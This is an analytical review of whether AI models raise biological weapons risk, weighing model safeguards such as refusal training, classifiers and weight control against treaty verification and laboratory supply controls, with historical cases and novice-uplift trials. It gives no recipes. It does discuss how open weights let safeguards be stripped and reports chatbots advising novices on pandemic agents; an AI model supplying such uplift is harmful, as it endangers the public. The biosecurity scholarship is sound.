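# AI-enabled biological weapons: safeguards on AI models compared with treaties and laboratory norms

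## The disagreement and the background it needs

Biological weapons use living organisms, or the toxins they produce, to kill or sicken people, animals or plants. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty in force since 1975, bans them. Attacks have been rare, in part because the weapons are hard to make. Since 2023, governments, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and scholars have argued over whether AI is making the weapons easier to produce, and over who should do something about it.

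Efforts to hinder misuse can target four governance layers: the AI model, the laboratory and its supplies, the state, and the treaty between states. AI-safety researchers and the companies that build the models have put most of their effort into the first layer. They want to make the model withhold dangerous help and to control who can obtain the model. Many arms-control scholars would rather strengthen the treaty, the scientific reviews under it, and the norms and controls that govern laboratories.

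Each programme rests on a claim about what makes biological weapons hard to build. A model that refuses to supply information hinders would-be attackers if information is mainly what they lack. If they can easily get it elsewhere, and mainly lack practised skill, a working team and the right materials, inspections or supply controls would do more. The value of any layer of protection therefore depends on which obstacle it acts on, and the main obstacle may well differ between a lone novice and a government with its own institutes.

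### Two kinds of AI model

Sundaram, who works on biological risk at Cambridge, complains that people tend to credit AI with "near-magical qualities", and asks them to say which kind of AI they mean. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text. Biological design tools learn from data such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design biological molecules.

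Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* and argued that these tools and language models carry different risks. Language models mostly widen access, because they can gather scattered knowledge, explain it to a beginner, and point out things the beginner did not know to ask about. A design tool mostly increases the maximum possible harm by letting skilled people attempt something worse than they could before. Together, the two could make that greater harm possible for more people. Sandbrink called most of this speculative at the time and offered the classification so that others could look for evidence.

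The boundary between language models and design tools has since become less clear. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, published in 2025 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, describes AI agents that read the scientific literature, design experiments and are beginning to connect to laboratory equipment. Such an agent can be a language model that uses a set of design tools.

The two kinds of model also differ in who controls them. Whoever holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run and alter it. Companies keep the weights of most leading chatbots on their own machines, so they can watch what users ask and change what the model will answer. Developers of design tools, in both universities and industry, have often published theirs. Sandbrink pointed out that anyone who downloads published weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer of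 such an open-weight model cannot recall it. "Model safeguards" are all the measures developers use to prevent misuse of a model: training it to refuse, running separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, monitoring accounts, vetting users, filtering the training data and restricting access to the weights.

Two more terms recur throughout the debate. Knowledge, equipment or research is dual use when it can serve both peaceful and hostile ends, as most of microbiology can. Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with AI than with the other resources available. A chatbot's answer can look alarming but provide no uplift if the person could have found the same information with a search engine in an afternoon. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests AI models, predicts that models will fall along a spectrum of uplift,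 with no single clear line between safe and dangerous ones.

### What the treaty bans

Under the BWC's general purpose criterion, whether any agent or technology is banned depends on its purpose. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs or machines. A laboratory may keep a dangerous organism to develop a vaccine, but not to use as a weapon. Sundaram concludes that using AI doesn't affect whether the treaty applies. The Chemical Weapons Convention follows the same rule, and both treaties cover toxins.

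The BWC already prohibits AI-designed biological weapons, so it doesn't need to be amended to make them illegal. But the treaty lacks verification, meaning procedures such as declarations and on-site inspections for checking whether a state complies. Its members set up a Working Group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the group moved from general debate to drafting text in 2025, but a procedural deadlock then stopped it from adopting a substantive report.

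Some supporters of the treaty do think its definition is too narrow. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) praises the general purpose criterion but objects to an implicit focus on human, animal and plant disease, and proposes widening the definition to include damage to infrastructure and "cyber-biothreats". That complaint is mostly about what a weapon harms, so it does not contradict Sundaram's point about AI. Arnold and Mauroni, who have spent their careers in US weapons policy, oppose it in *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026) because they fear that attempts to redefine biological weapons will leave the term meaningless.

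### How the worry arose in 2023

The current argument began in spring 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and the tests used to assess them. OpenAI's concern was fairly modest, according to *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, a 2024 article by Lentzos, Littlewood, Wingo and Muti in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The company worried that GPT-4 could shorten the search for public but hard-to-find information, which would most help individuals and groups without scientific training.

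A few weeks later the journal Science reported on a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The organisers asked students without a science background to use chatbots to find out how someone might obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named four candidates and given advice on acquiring them. The story spread widely, but it is weak evidence of uplift because, as Sandbrink explained that same year, no comparison group tried the same task with an ordinary internet search. The exercise also involved no laboratory work. It showed that the chatbots of early 2023 would discuss the subject with novices, but not whether the novices were any closer to a weapon.

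Politicians still moved quickly. Before the United Kingdom's AI safety summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and the summit's declaration referred to potentially catastrophic harm. At about the same time, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that called for a study of the danger. The order also required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. This is a control on laboratory supplies, so even the first official response was not limited to AI models.

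Intelligence experts in the British government were also sceptical, and in July 2023 they compared AI to an extremely junior analyst. That comparison is now out of date. In June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise, stated that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in their own specialities. Arguments from 2023 and 2024 about how little chatbots know apply to models that the leading developers have long since replaced, but those about the steps that come after acquiring knowledge have held up better.

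### The arms-control scholars

Lentzos and colleagues stress those later steps. In an article sponsored by the US State Department's arms-control bureau, they note that biological attacks are rare and ask why more states and terrorist groups had not succeeded with the weapons if they were so simple. They argue that living organisms evolve and react to handling, so a weapons maker faces long trial and error at every stage, and skill in working with the organisms is a greater barrier than obtaining them. They grant that language models may make dual-use knowledge easier for non-experts to reach, but reply that a competent searcher could find much or all of it anyway.

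They ask for a structured assessment of AI by individual states, independent experts or a scientific advisory body within the BWC. Apathy is one of the two targets of their title. Their reassurance covers only AI "in its current configurations" and "the next few years". Quoting the article in late 2026 as proof that AI poses no danger would misrepresent both its position and its time frame.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University makes a sharper version of the case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. "De-skilling" is the idea that a new technology removes the need for expertise. She observes that people have predicted this about one innovation after another since the 1980s, and argues that they keep overrating written instructions and underrating tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and by working beside others. Assessments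 also tend to stop at the design of an agent, although an agent is still a long way from a weapon. She recommends stronger export controls and BWC verification with on-site inspections, which she thinks would disrupt a covert programme even if inspectors caught nobody. She wants policymakers to avoid making regulation their first response to new technology. She also says outright that this does not make AI benign, and proposes that researchers observe what scientists can and cannot do with it in real experiments.

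Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, accepts that AI can be a concern for weapons development but says the "possibility remains distant". She is more interested in using AI to support the treaty, since it could search publications, procurement records and satellite images for signs of illicit work. She warns against relying on technology to solve that problem too, because software cannot assess tacit skill and is poor at inferring intent.

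Sundaram's view is the closest to the other camp's. She agrees that instructions from a chatbot are unlikely to be enough and that projects stall when they move into the physical world. But she also asks what happens when AI trains people interactively and laboratories automate more of their work, since both could weaken the barrier that her colleagues rely on. She also warns that people could use AI to erode the norm against biological weapons by spreading stories in which these weapons look useful or necessary. Filters on technical answers would not prevent this.

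### The AI companies and biosecurity groups

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given the best-known statement of the opposing worry. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the training. In an essay, Amodei fears that AI will make up for their lack of training, since "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, from the AI publication Transformer, quotes the essay and adds that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

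The companies concentrate on what their models will say and to whom because they fear this gap. Their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, reports that leading developers have committed to researching, implementing and sharing safeguards against biological misuse. SecureBio wants more than company promises, and asks the US government to give independent evaluators real access to models, support standard tests of biological capability, and keep advanced biological capabilities away from unverified users by default. It complains that companies now make these decisions largely alone, and that officials improvise when a release alarms them.

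SecureBio concedes the arms-control scholars' central point that harm in biology "requires physical execution", with materials, equipment and all the constraints of a laboratory. It disagrees with them about how much expert judgement a model can now supply along the way, including help when an experiment goes wrong. Brent and McKelvey (2025), writing for the research organisation RAND, go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They challenge the importance of tacit knowledge itself and warn that safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security. This seems the most important point in dispute, because if they are right, the main barrier the sceptics cite is already weaker than it looks.

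### Where the camps overlap

Both camps are less united than they sound in summary. On the security side, James Lewis, in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), calls proposals for an international agreement on the subject "disconnected from reality". Arnold and Mauroni allow that fears about AI "may be valid", but their priority is the weapons that states have had since the Cold War, and the American offices that used to study them and have now closed. Among AI researchers, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise and rigorous experiments before anyone drew firm conclusions. Lentzos and colleagues had made a similar request three months earlier.

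Hardly anyone who works on AI safety argues against the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). SecureBio's proposals leave it out and are addressed to the US government. Others have raised AI at the BWC in Geneva. In February 2026, people from the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, two AI safety organisations, spoke at a briefing on advanced AI that the UN's disarmament research institute held for BWC members (UNIDIR, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, 2026). A working group from a dialogue that INHR/CNAS (2025) convened met experts at the BWC in Geneva and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the same year.

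The AI companies also support safeguards other than filters. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI all signed the June 2026 letter, which asks Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and keep records. The leaders of SecureBio and NTI also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. They could agree because the request does not depend on a particular view of AI. The letter describes the evidence on present-day threats as "genuinely mixed" and bases its request on a weakness in the supply chain that biologists have known about for two decades.

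Several institutions support both programmes. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* calls for technical guardrails coupled with national and international governance. The signatories of the accompanying statement include biosecurity specialists, an Anthropic employee and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A year later, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described the treaty as facing "a defining test". UNIDIR (2026) held meetings that August on a permanent scientific advisory body for the BWC and on practical tools such as an index that grades the risk of AI-enabled biological tools. UNIDIR's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) places AI among several threats that a stronger treaty must cover, including attacks on agriculture and materiel.

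The nonproliferation scholars who ran a conference at Asilomar, California, in April 2026 reached a similar position. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) ask developers to assess new capabilities before release and call for international collaboration in line with the BWC.

The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that several leading AI laboratories restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models might help novices. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that evidence should come before rules, because rules based on worst cases tend to be costly and ineffective, as she says several biosecurity projects were after the attacks of September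 2001. Which policy is better depends a good deal on how strong the barriers to making biological weapons were before AI.

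## What has made biological weapons hard to make

Governments have tried to make biological weapons fairly often, mostly with poor results. The introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an NTI-commissioned collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, counts 44 countries that have come under suspicion since 1915, of which 23 had or probably had a programme. As far as anyone knows, only the United States and the Soviet Union developed weapons that could spread an agent over a large area, and no terrorist group has done so.

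Historians and sociologists who study these programmes explain the poor record by obstacles that fall under six headings:

1. Intent. Someone has to want a biological weapon more than the other weapons on offer, and keep wanting it for years.
2. Written knowledge. This covers whatever a paper, a manual or a chatbot can convey in words.
3. Tacit knowledge. Written instructions leave out the practised skill of the people who wrote them.
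4. Materials. A programme needs organisms, equipment and supplies.
5. Joining the stages. Production, testing and delivery each call for different specialists, and a failure at any stage can ruin the work of the earlier ones.
6. Staying hidden. The treaty ban, and ordinary policing, force nearly everyone who tries this to work in secret.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the difficulty of making biological weapons lies in tacit knowledge (3) and in joining the stages (5). Warnings about the weapons usually concentrate on written knowledge (2) and materials (4), a habit she thinks analysts picked up from nuclear weapons. As she explains in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, nobody can build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and the technology for making them is expensive, specialised and closely guarded. Biological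 equipment is sold commercially, so people who look for the same kind of barrier find none and conclude that biological weapons must be easy to make.

### Why most states did without

The other five barriers matter only if a country wants biological weapons. Germany had many skilled biologists during the Second World War, but Hitler forbade a biological weapons programme. The SS pursued the work against his orders. Allied intelligence inferred from Germany's expertise that it must have a programme.

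Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count about two dozen organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century, with never more than ten running at once. Most employed fewer than a hundred people and never had an effective weapon. Their main explanation for why so few states followed through is that armed forces have found little use for biological weapons. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale use they find, and Britain, France and the United States all gave up their programmes and relied on nuclear weapons.

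Bureaucracy better explains why programmes began. In several countries, influential scientific advisers pushed for a programme with only a vague idea of how soldiers would use the weapons, and officials sometimes looked for a military purpose afterwards. Institutional politics could also deprive a programme of support. The American programme suffered from repeated reorganisation and low priority, as Lynn Eden notes in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

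Cross and Carus argue that states have refrained from using biological weapons more because the weapons lack military value than because people find them morally repugnant. They point out that states readily sign bans on weapons they don't value, and that recent challenges to the norm have not brought more programmes. Michelle Bentley disagrees in her chapter of *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, where she attributes the restraint to a taboo. Some analysts think these weapons would give a real military advantage, and if they are right, uselessness can't explain why almost nobody uses them. Cross and Carus admit that the motives behind most programmes are unknown, so the historical record can't easily separate the two explanations. The difference matters for policy because a new technology could make the weapons more useful without making them less repugnant.

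The argument that biological weapons are militarily useless is also weaker away from the battlefield. Cross and Carus themselves expect some states to stay interested in assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock, where deniability is valuable. They also make an exception for apocalyptic groups, though they say extensive searches have found no such group today. Conventional terrorists have cheaper options. Philip Egert, another of the reviewers, asks why an organisation would spend years on a weapon that may not work when it could use explosives on a date of its choosing.

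Warnings about biological weapons can make groups want them. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group had noticed these weapons because its enemies kept repeating how easily they could be made. Al-Qaeda never got beyond exploring the idea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that officials should publicize how hard the weapons are to make rather than how easy.

### Skill that documents leave out

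Many programmes had the literature and the equipment and still failed. Iraq's ran for about two decades with ample money and foreign suppliers. It had bought machinery for large-scale production, which counts as a material (4), but could not use it at that scale until an expert who had done the work before joined in the late 1980s.

The idea of tacit knowledge in science goes back to Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author, recounts his argument in the 1960s that scientists depend on learned practices and unstated standards as well as on explicit methods. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds an account of who holds this knowledge. She finds it in individuals, teams and organisations, and argues that a programme needs all three.

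Scientists build up skill over years of practice and may be unaware of some of it. A scientist can handle a culture in a way that is essential to success without noticing, and so never think to write it down. Someone who works beside that scientist for long enough can pick up the habit, often without either of them realising it.

A team develops knowledge that no single member fully has. Each person knows their own part and how it fits with the others' work, and most of the shared knowledge is lost when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits of reasoning and ways of arranging work can also help people learn from one another or prevent it. The United States lost some of this kind of knowledge about nuclear weapons when many specialists retired after the Cold War. In the early 2000s, the government had trouble reproducing a foam it had once made for Trident missile warheads.

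Her best case is Stepnogorsk, a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan. A Russian institute had designed an anthrax weapon and sent the plant extensive documents and samples to begin production. The staff could not make the weapon, and they overcame the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and surroundings then took three more years of experiment. The transfer took five years in total, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

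Stepnogorsk is useful evidence because many of the other barriers were absent. The state wanted the weapon and had already made it work once, and the plant had the documents, the samples and the backing of a superpower. The delay must therefore have come mostly from the need for skill and the difficulty of adapting the process to a new place. A smaller group might not need production on that scale, however, so the case is weaker evidence of how long a cruder effort would take.

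Vector, a Soviet facility, needed about five years and on-site help from the weapon's designers to produce a smallpox weapon, even though it had experienced virologists and a smallpox expert as its director. Former American weapons scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades to learn how to work with their agents, although the programme had recruited from leading universities. She found that peaceful expertise did not transfer easily to weapons work. She also found that skill with one organism was of limited use with another, so a group that fails with one agent and tries a second may be starting again.

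### Joining the stages, in secret

Even a programme with many experts has to get them to work together. The United States spent 27 years and an estimated $700 million, and produced only a small arsenal of bombs and no missile to deliver them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames this partly on management. The programme never had anyone like Leslie Groves, the general who ran the wartime atomic bomb project and kept politicians and scientists informed about each other, so its funding and political support were unsteady. In the Soviet Union, rival authorities and rigid planning encouraged people to follow correct procedure and sometimes to falsify results.

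Secrecy makes biological weapons harder to develop. Scientists solve problems by talking to colleagues, visiting other laboratories and comparing failures, but a covert programme separates its staff and restricts what each person may know. The 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley) found that small state programmes and terrorist groups faced the same organisational constraints as large programmes, and that the need to hide made those constraints worse. Leaders of covert programmes also tend to choose staff for loyalty. Iraq's regime, for example, replaced professional scientists with reliable members of the ruling party.

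Staying hidden makes it harder for a programme to build up tacit knowledge and join the stages of its work, which is also why she values the disruption that inspections cause. Freedom from interference is not enough, though. South Africa's political and military leaders left the director of their programme alone, and by her account he used its resources to enrich himself.

Kathleen Vogel argues that threat assessments routinely leave out this social side of weapons work. In Egert's summary, she describes a "technological frame" in which analysts put technical factors first and neglect the social setting in which people use technology. A related mistake is to assume that a technology can't be stopped once it is under way. She makes the same criticism in Centrum Balticum when she warns against relying on AI to monitor the treaty.

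Even people who have made biological weapons can overlook what they know. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He thought it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process, and at each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know or someone else it would have to recruit. By the end he had changed his mind. She reports the same pattern among veterans of the American weapons program. This is modest evidence, because she had a view and chose the questions, but it fits the idea that experts stop noticing their own skill.

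Vogel's advice is hard to follow because an intelligence agency can count purchases and photograph buildings, but can't easily find out from a distance whether a laboratory's staff trust one another.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the most extensive known attempt to produce biological weapons outside a government. It began trying in 1990, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical nerve agent. By then it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Its status as a religious organisation protected it from much police attention. What outsiders know about its biological weapons work comes largely from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on the accounts of key insiders, some of them in prison or on death row.

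Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and that the head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology. The cult released large amounts of material in and around Tokyo on several occasions. As far as anyone can tell, nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes Aum Shinrikyo's failure to make a working biological weapon to missing expertise, an interfering leader and the demands of secrecy. Bleek agrees that tacit knowledge mattered, noting that the head of the programme had trained on viruses but was trying to work with bacteria. At the launch of the first edition of the insider study, the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained person can make chemical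 weapons by following the recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's chemists did make sarin that killed people, which fits this contrast.

But Bleek also thinks the most likely explanation for the biological failure is that Aum never had a sufficiently dangerous organism, and he calls obtaining one probably the greatest hurdle for terrorists. That is a barrier of materials (4), which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley ranks low. The two accounts are partly compatible. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that someone could trace the purchase, so the need to hide made materials harder to get, and a more skilled team might have noticed that its organism wasn't dangerous enough. Still, Aum is a poor basis for saying that materials don't matter to terrorists, even if they matter less to states.

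Aum Shinrikyo's failure does not prove that a better-run group would also fail. Bleek finds so many faults that correcting any one would probably not have been enough, but he blames the cult's bungling about as much as the inherent difficulty of the task. Its members had short attention spans and also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. But they kept going after each failure, and their violence escalated when they faced no consequences, so Bleek treats a failed attack as a possible warning of a better one.

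### How much the record proves

Two dozen state programmes and a handful of terrorist efforts are a weak basis for prediction, and secrecy makes it weaker. The Allies overrated Germany's programme and had no idea of the extent of Japan's, and American analysts later grossly underestimated the Soviet one. Cross and Carus point out that covert poisonings by Rhodesia and South Africa came to light years afterwards. Any programme that worked and stayed secret would be missing from the record, so the known cases may make failure look more common than it was. The US government stated in April 2025 that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, but outsiders know little about how capable they are.

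Bad management makes past failures even harder to interpret. Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, found the Soviet programme so dysfunctional that he wondered how it had produced anything useful. He concluded that its failure to genetically engineer novel weapons is a poor test of whether a competent programme could.

Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, questions what counts as success. States wanted a weapon that they could aim, that worked quickly and predictably, and that did not endanger their own troops. Someone who only wants to kill a great many people does not need most of that. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the Soviet Union did not yet have a finished anthrax weapon at the time.

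She replied that Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still under development. She defines a weapon as something that someone can deliver and that causes mass casualties, so she also leaves out the American cult that spread salmonella in Oregon in 1984. This clarifies her definition but doesn't resolve Hymans's worry, since an unfinished product could evidently have killed a lot of people. South Africa's programme raises a similar difficulty, because she counts it as a failure even though it supplied death squads with the assassination weapons they had asked for. The barriers are therefore highest for large and reliable military weapons, and the record provides less evidence about cruder ones.

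Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not claim that the barriers are permanent. When Montgomery suggested that governments might simply let their enemies waste effort on something so difficult, she objected that what is unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another. Whether AI changes the setting enough is a separate question, and she is more confident than some of her readers that the barriers will hold. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a summary of her book on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagrees with her on two main points, one of which is her optimism that progress in biotechnology will not drastically erode the barriers.

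### Whether the skill can be put into words

In a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey challenge the importance of tacit knowledge, which they define as knowledge for a technical project that people can't easily put into words. They want safety assessors to stop presuming that a weapons maker needs it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* points out that, by this definition, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. Brent and McKelvey therefore break the supposed skill down into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and ask whether a language model can describe each one.

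Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist, who had no scientific training and taught himself to make explosives from material he found online. He had to choose between methods and deal with repeated problems, and he kept notes to instruct others. They judge his chemistry to have been more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. The case shows that a determined amateur can learn a long technical task without a teacher. But it comes from chemistry, where Danzig thinks written instructions are much more useful than in biology, and counting complicated steps does not measure the difficulty of keeping something alive. Breivik's manifesto also recommended biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he could make one.

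Brent and McKelvey also questioned three language models from 2024 about a demanding task in virology and judged the guidance accurate. This is direct evidence that models can supply written knowledge (2), including much that a beginner once had to ask an expert for. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge (3), because a novice may not be able to carry out accurate advice. They call for better tests of models, but conceded in the first version of their paper (June 2025) that it may already be too late for these to make a difference.

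Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, usually while working side by side. She objects that her opponents treat this part as all tacit knowledge, leaving out the skill that people don't know they have and the knowledge that exists only in a team. Both sides agree that some tacit knowledge can be written down, but they disagree about how much, and about whether a model that answers questions can replace a colleague in the lab.

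Her second reply is that novices can't tell whether the advice is right. She says AI-generated instructions have contained critical errors, and that spotting them takes expertise novices lack. An expert could catch the mistake but would still have to test the corrected version in the laboratory. This point weakens as models become more accurate, because novices have less need to check advice that is nearly always correct. Even a beginner can also see from a failed experiment that something has gone wrong, as Breivik did, although they may not know what.

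The rest of her reply applies even to perfect instructions, which people still have to carry out by hand and adapt to the equipment, supplies and staff they have. The staff at Stepnogorsk found this even with documents written by the weapon's own designers. Unlike those documents, a chatbot can answer questions at every step. Only laboratory trials that compare novices working with and without AI can measure how much this helps them put instructions into practice.

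## What AI has been measured to change

Until 2026, most of the public evidence on uplift came from written exercises. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND asked small teams to play attackers and write plans, some with a chatbot and the internet, others with the internet alone. Expert graders found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The chatbots dated from 2023, so the result is out of date, but later researchers kept the comparison with an internet-only group.

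AI companies then ran their own trials. Anthropic saw notable uplift when novices used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a weapon, which contributed to its decision to put the model under stricter protections in 2025. But Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that uplift studies of that period sometimes had only eight to ten participants. Their study and a laboratory trial, both from February 2026, are much larger, but their results seem to conflict on how much AI helps.

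### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

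An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, so the results show what the models could do, which may be more than the public could get from them. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using a chatbot.

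The researchers chose five tasks as safe stand-ins for building a virus from its known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They received a goal for each one and a list of the laboratory's stock, which included irrelevant items, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

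The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is one person and could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

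The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences in the full sample was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without. This comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out, and so loses some of the protection of random assignment. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

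Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. AI might therefore have somewhat reduced novices' chances or more than doubled them, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, which is a reason to check the estimate in another trial.

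Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The researchers suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, which is plausible, but the trial stopped after eight weeks and can't confirm it. These models appear to have modestly helped novices start and advance, but the trial did not show that they helped novices complete the whole sequence.

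The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio and the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum. Each had one representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted them about the design but gave them no authority over it. This may matter to readers because the result suits the companies in some respects. However, the researchers had registered their main measure in advance and graded the samples blind, so a funder would have had little room to influence the headline figure.

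### What it says about tacit knowledge

More than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult, because scientists traditionally learn from a mentor how to use sterile technique and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. These novices learned from videos, web pages and repeated attempts. This supports Brent and McKelvey's suspicion that people overstate how much laboratory skill requires a teacher, although it has little to do with AI.

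Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Watching someone handle cells probably conveys some tacit knowledge that a chatbot's written answer does not. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users came to see the chatbots as less helpful, while the people without AI became more convinced that they were missing out.

The chatbots did worst at helping people assemble DNA, largely because of errors in written knowledge. They often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Novices evidently had trouble spotting the errors, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had warned. The low completion rate therefore doesn't prove that tacit knowledge keeps novices out, since some of the failures came from bad information that later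 models may correct.

The trial also can't test the kinds of tacit knowledge held by teams and organisations, because everyone worked alone. Participants didn't face most of the other barriers to making a weapon either. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and its stock, and nobody had to work in secret. They also simplified some of the tasks and set them separately, so nobody had to combine them into one continuous project. Even under these conditions, only about one person in seventeen completed the central tasks. A novice working alone and in hiding would presumably do worse in the same eight weeks, though a determined one could spend much longer on the work.

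### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Ten had backgrounds outside science and engineering, in subjects such as English and philosophy. These ten answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long exercise each, with or without AI. The problems came from eight benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and exercises, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

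AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. The AI group did better on seven of the eight benchmarks.

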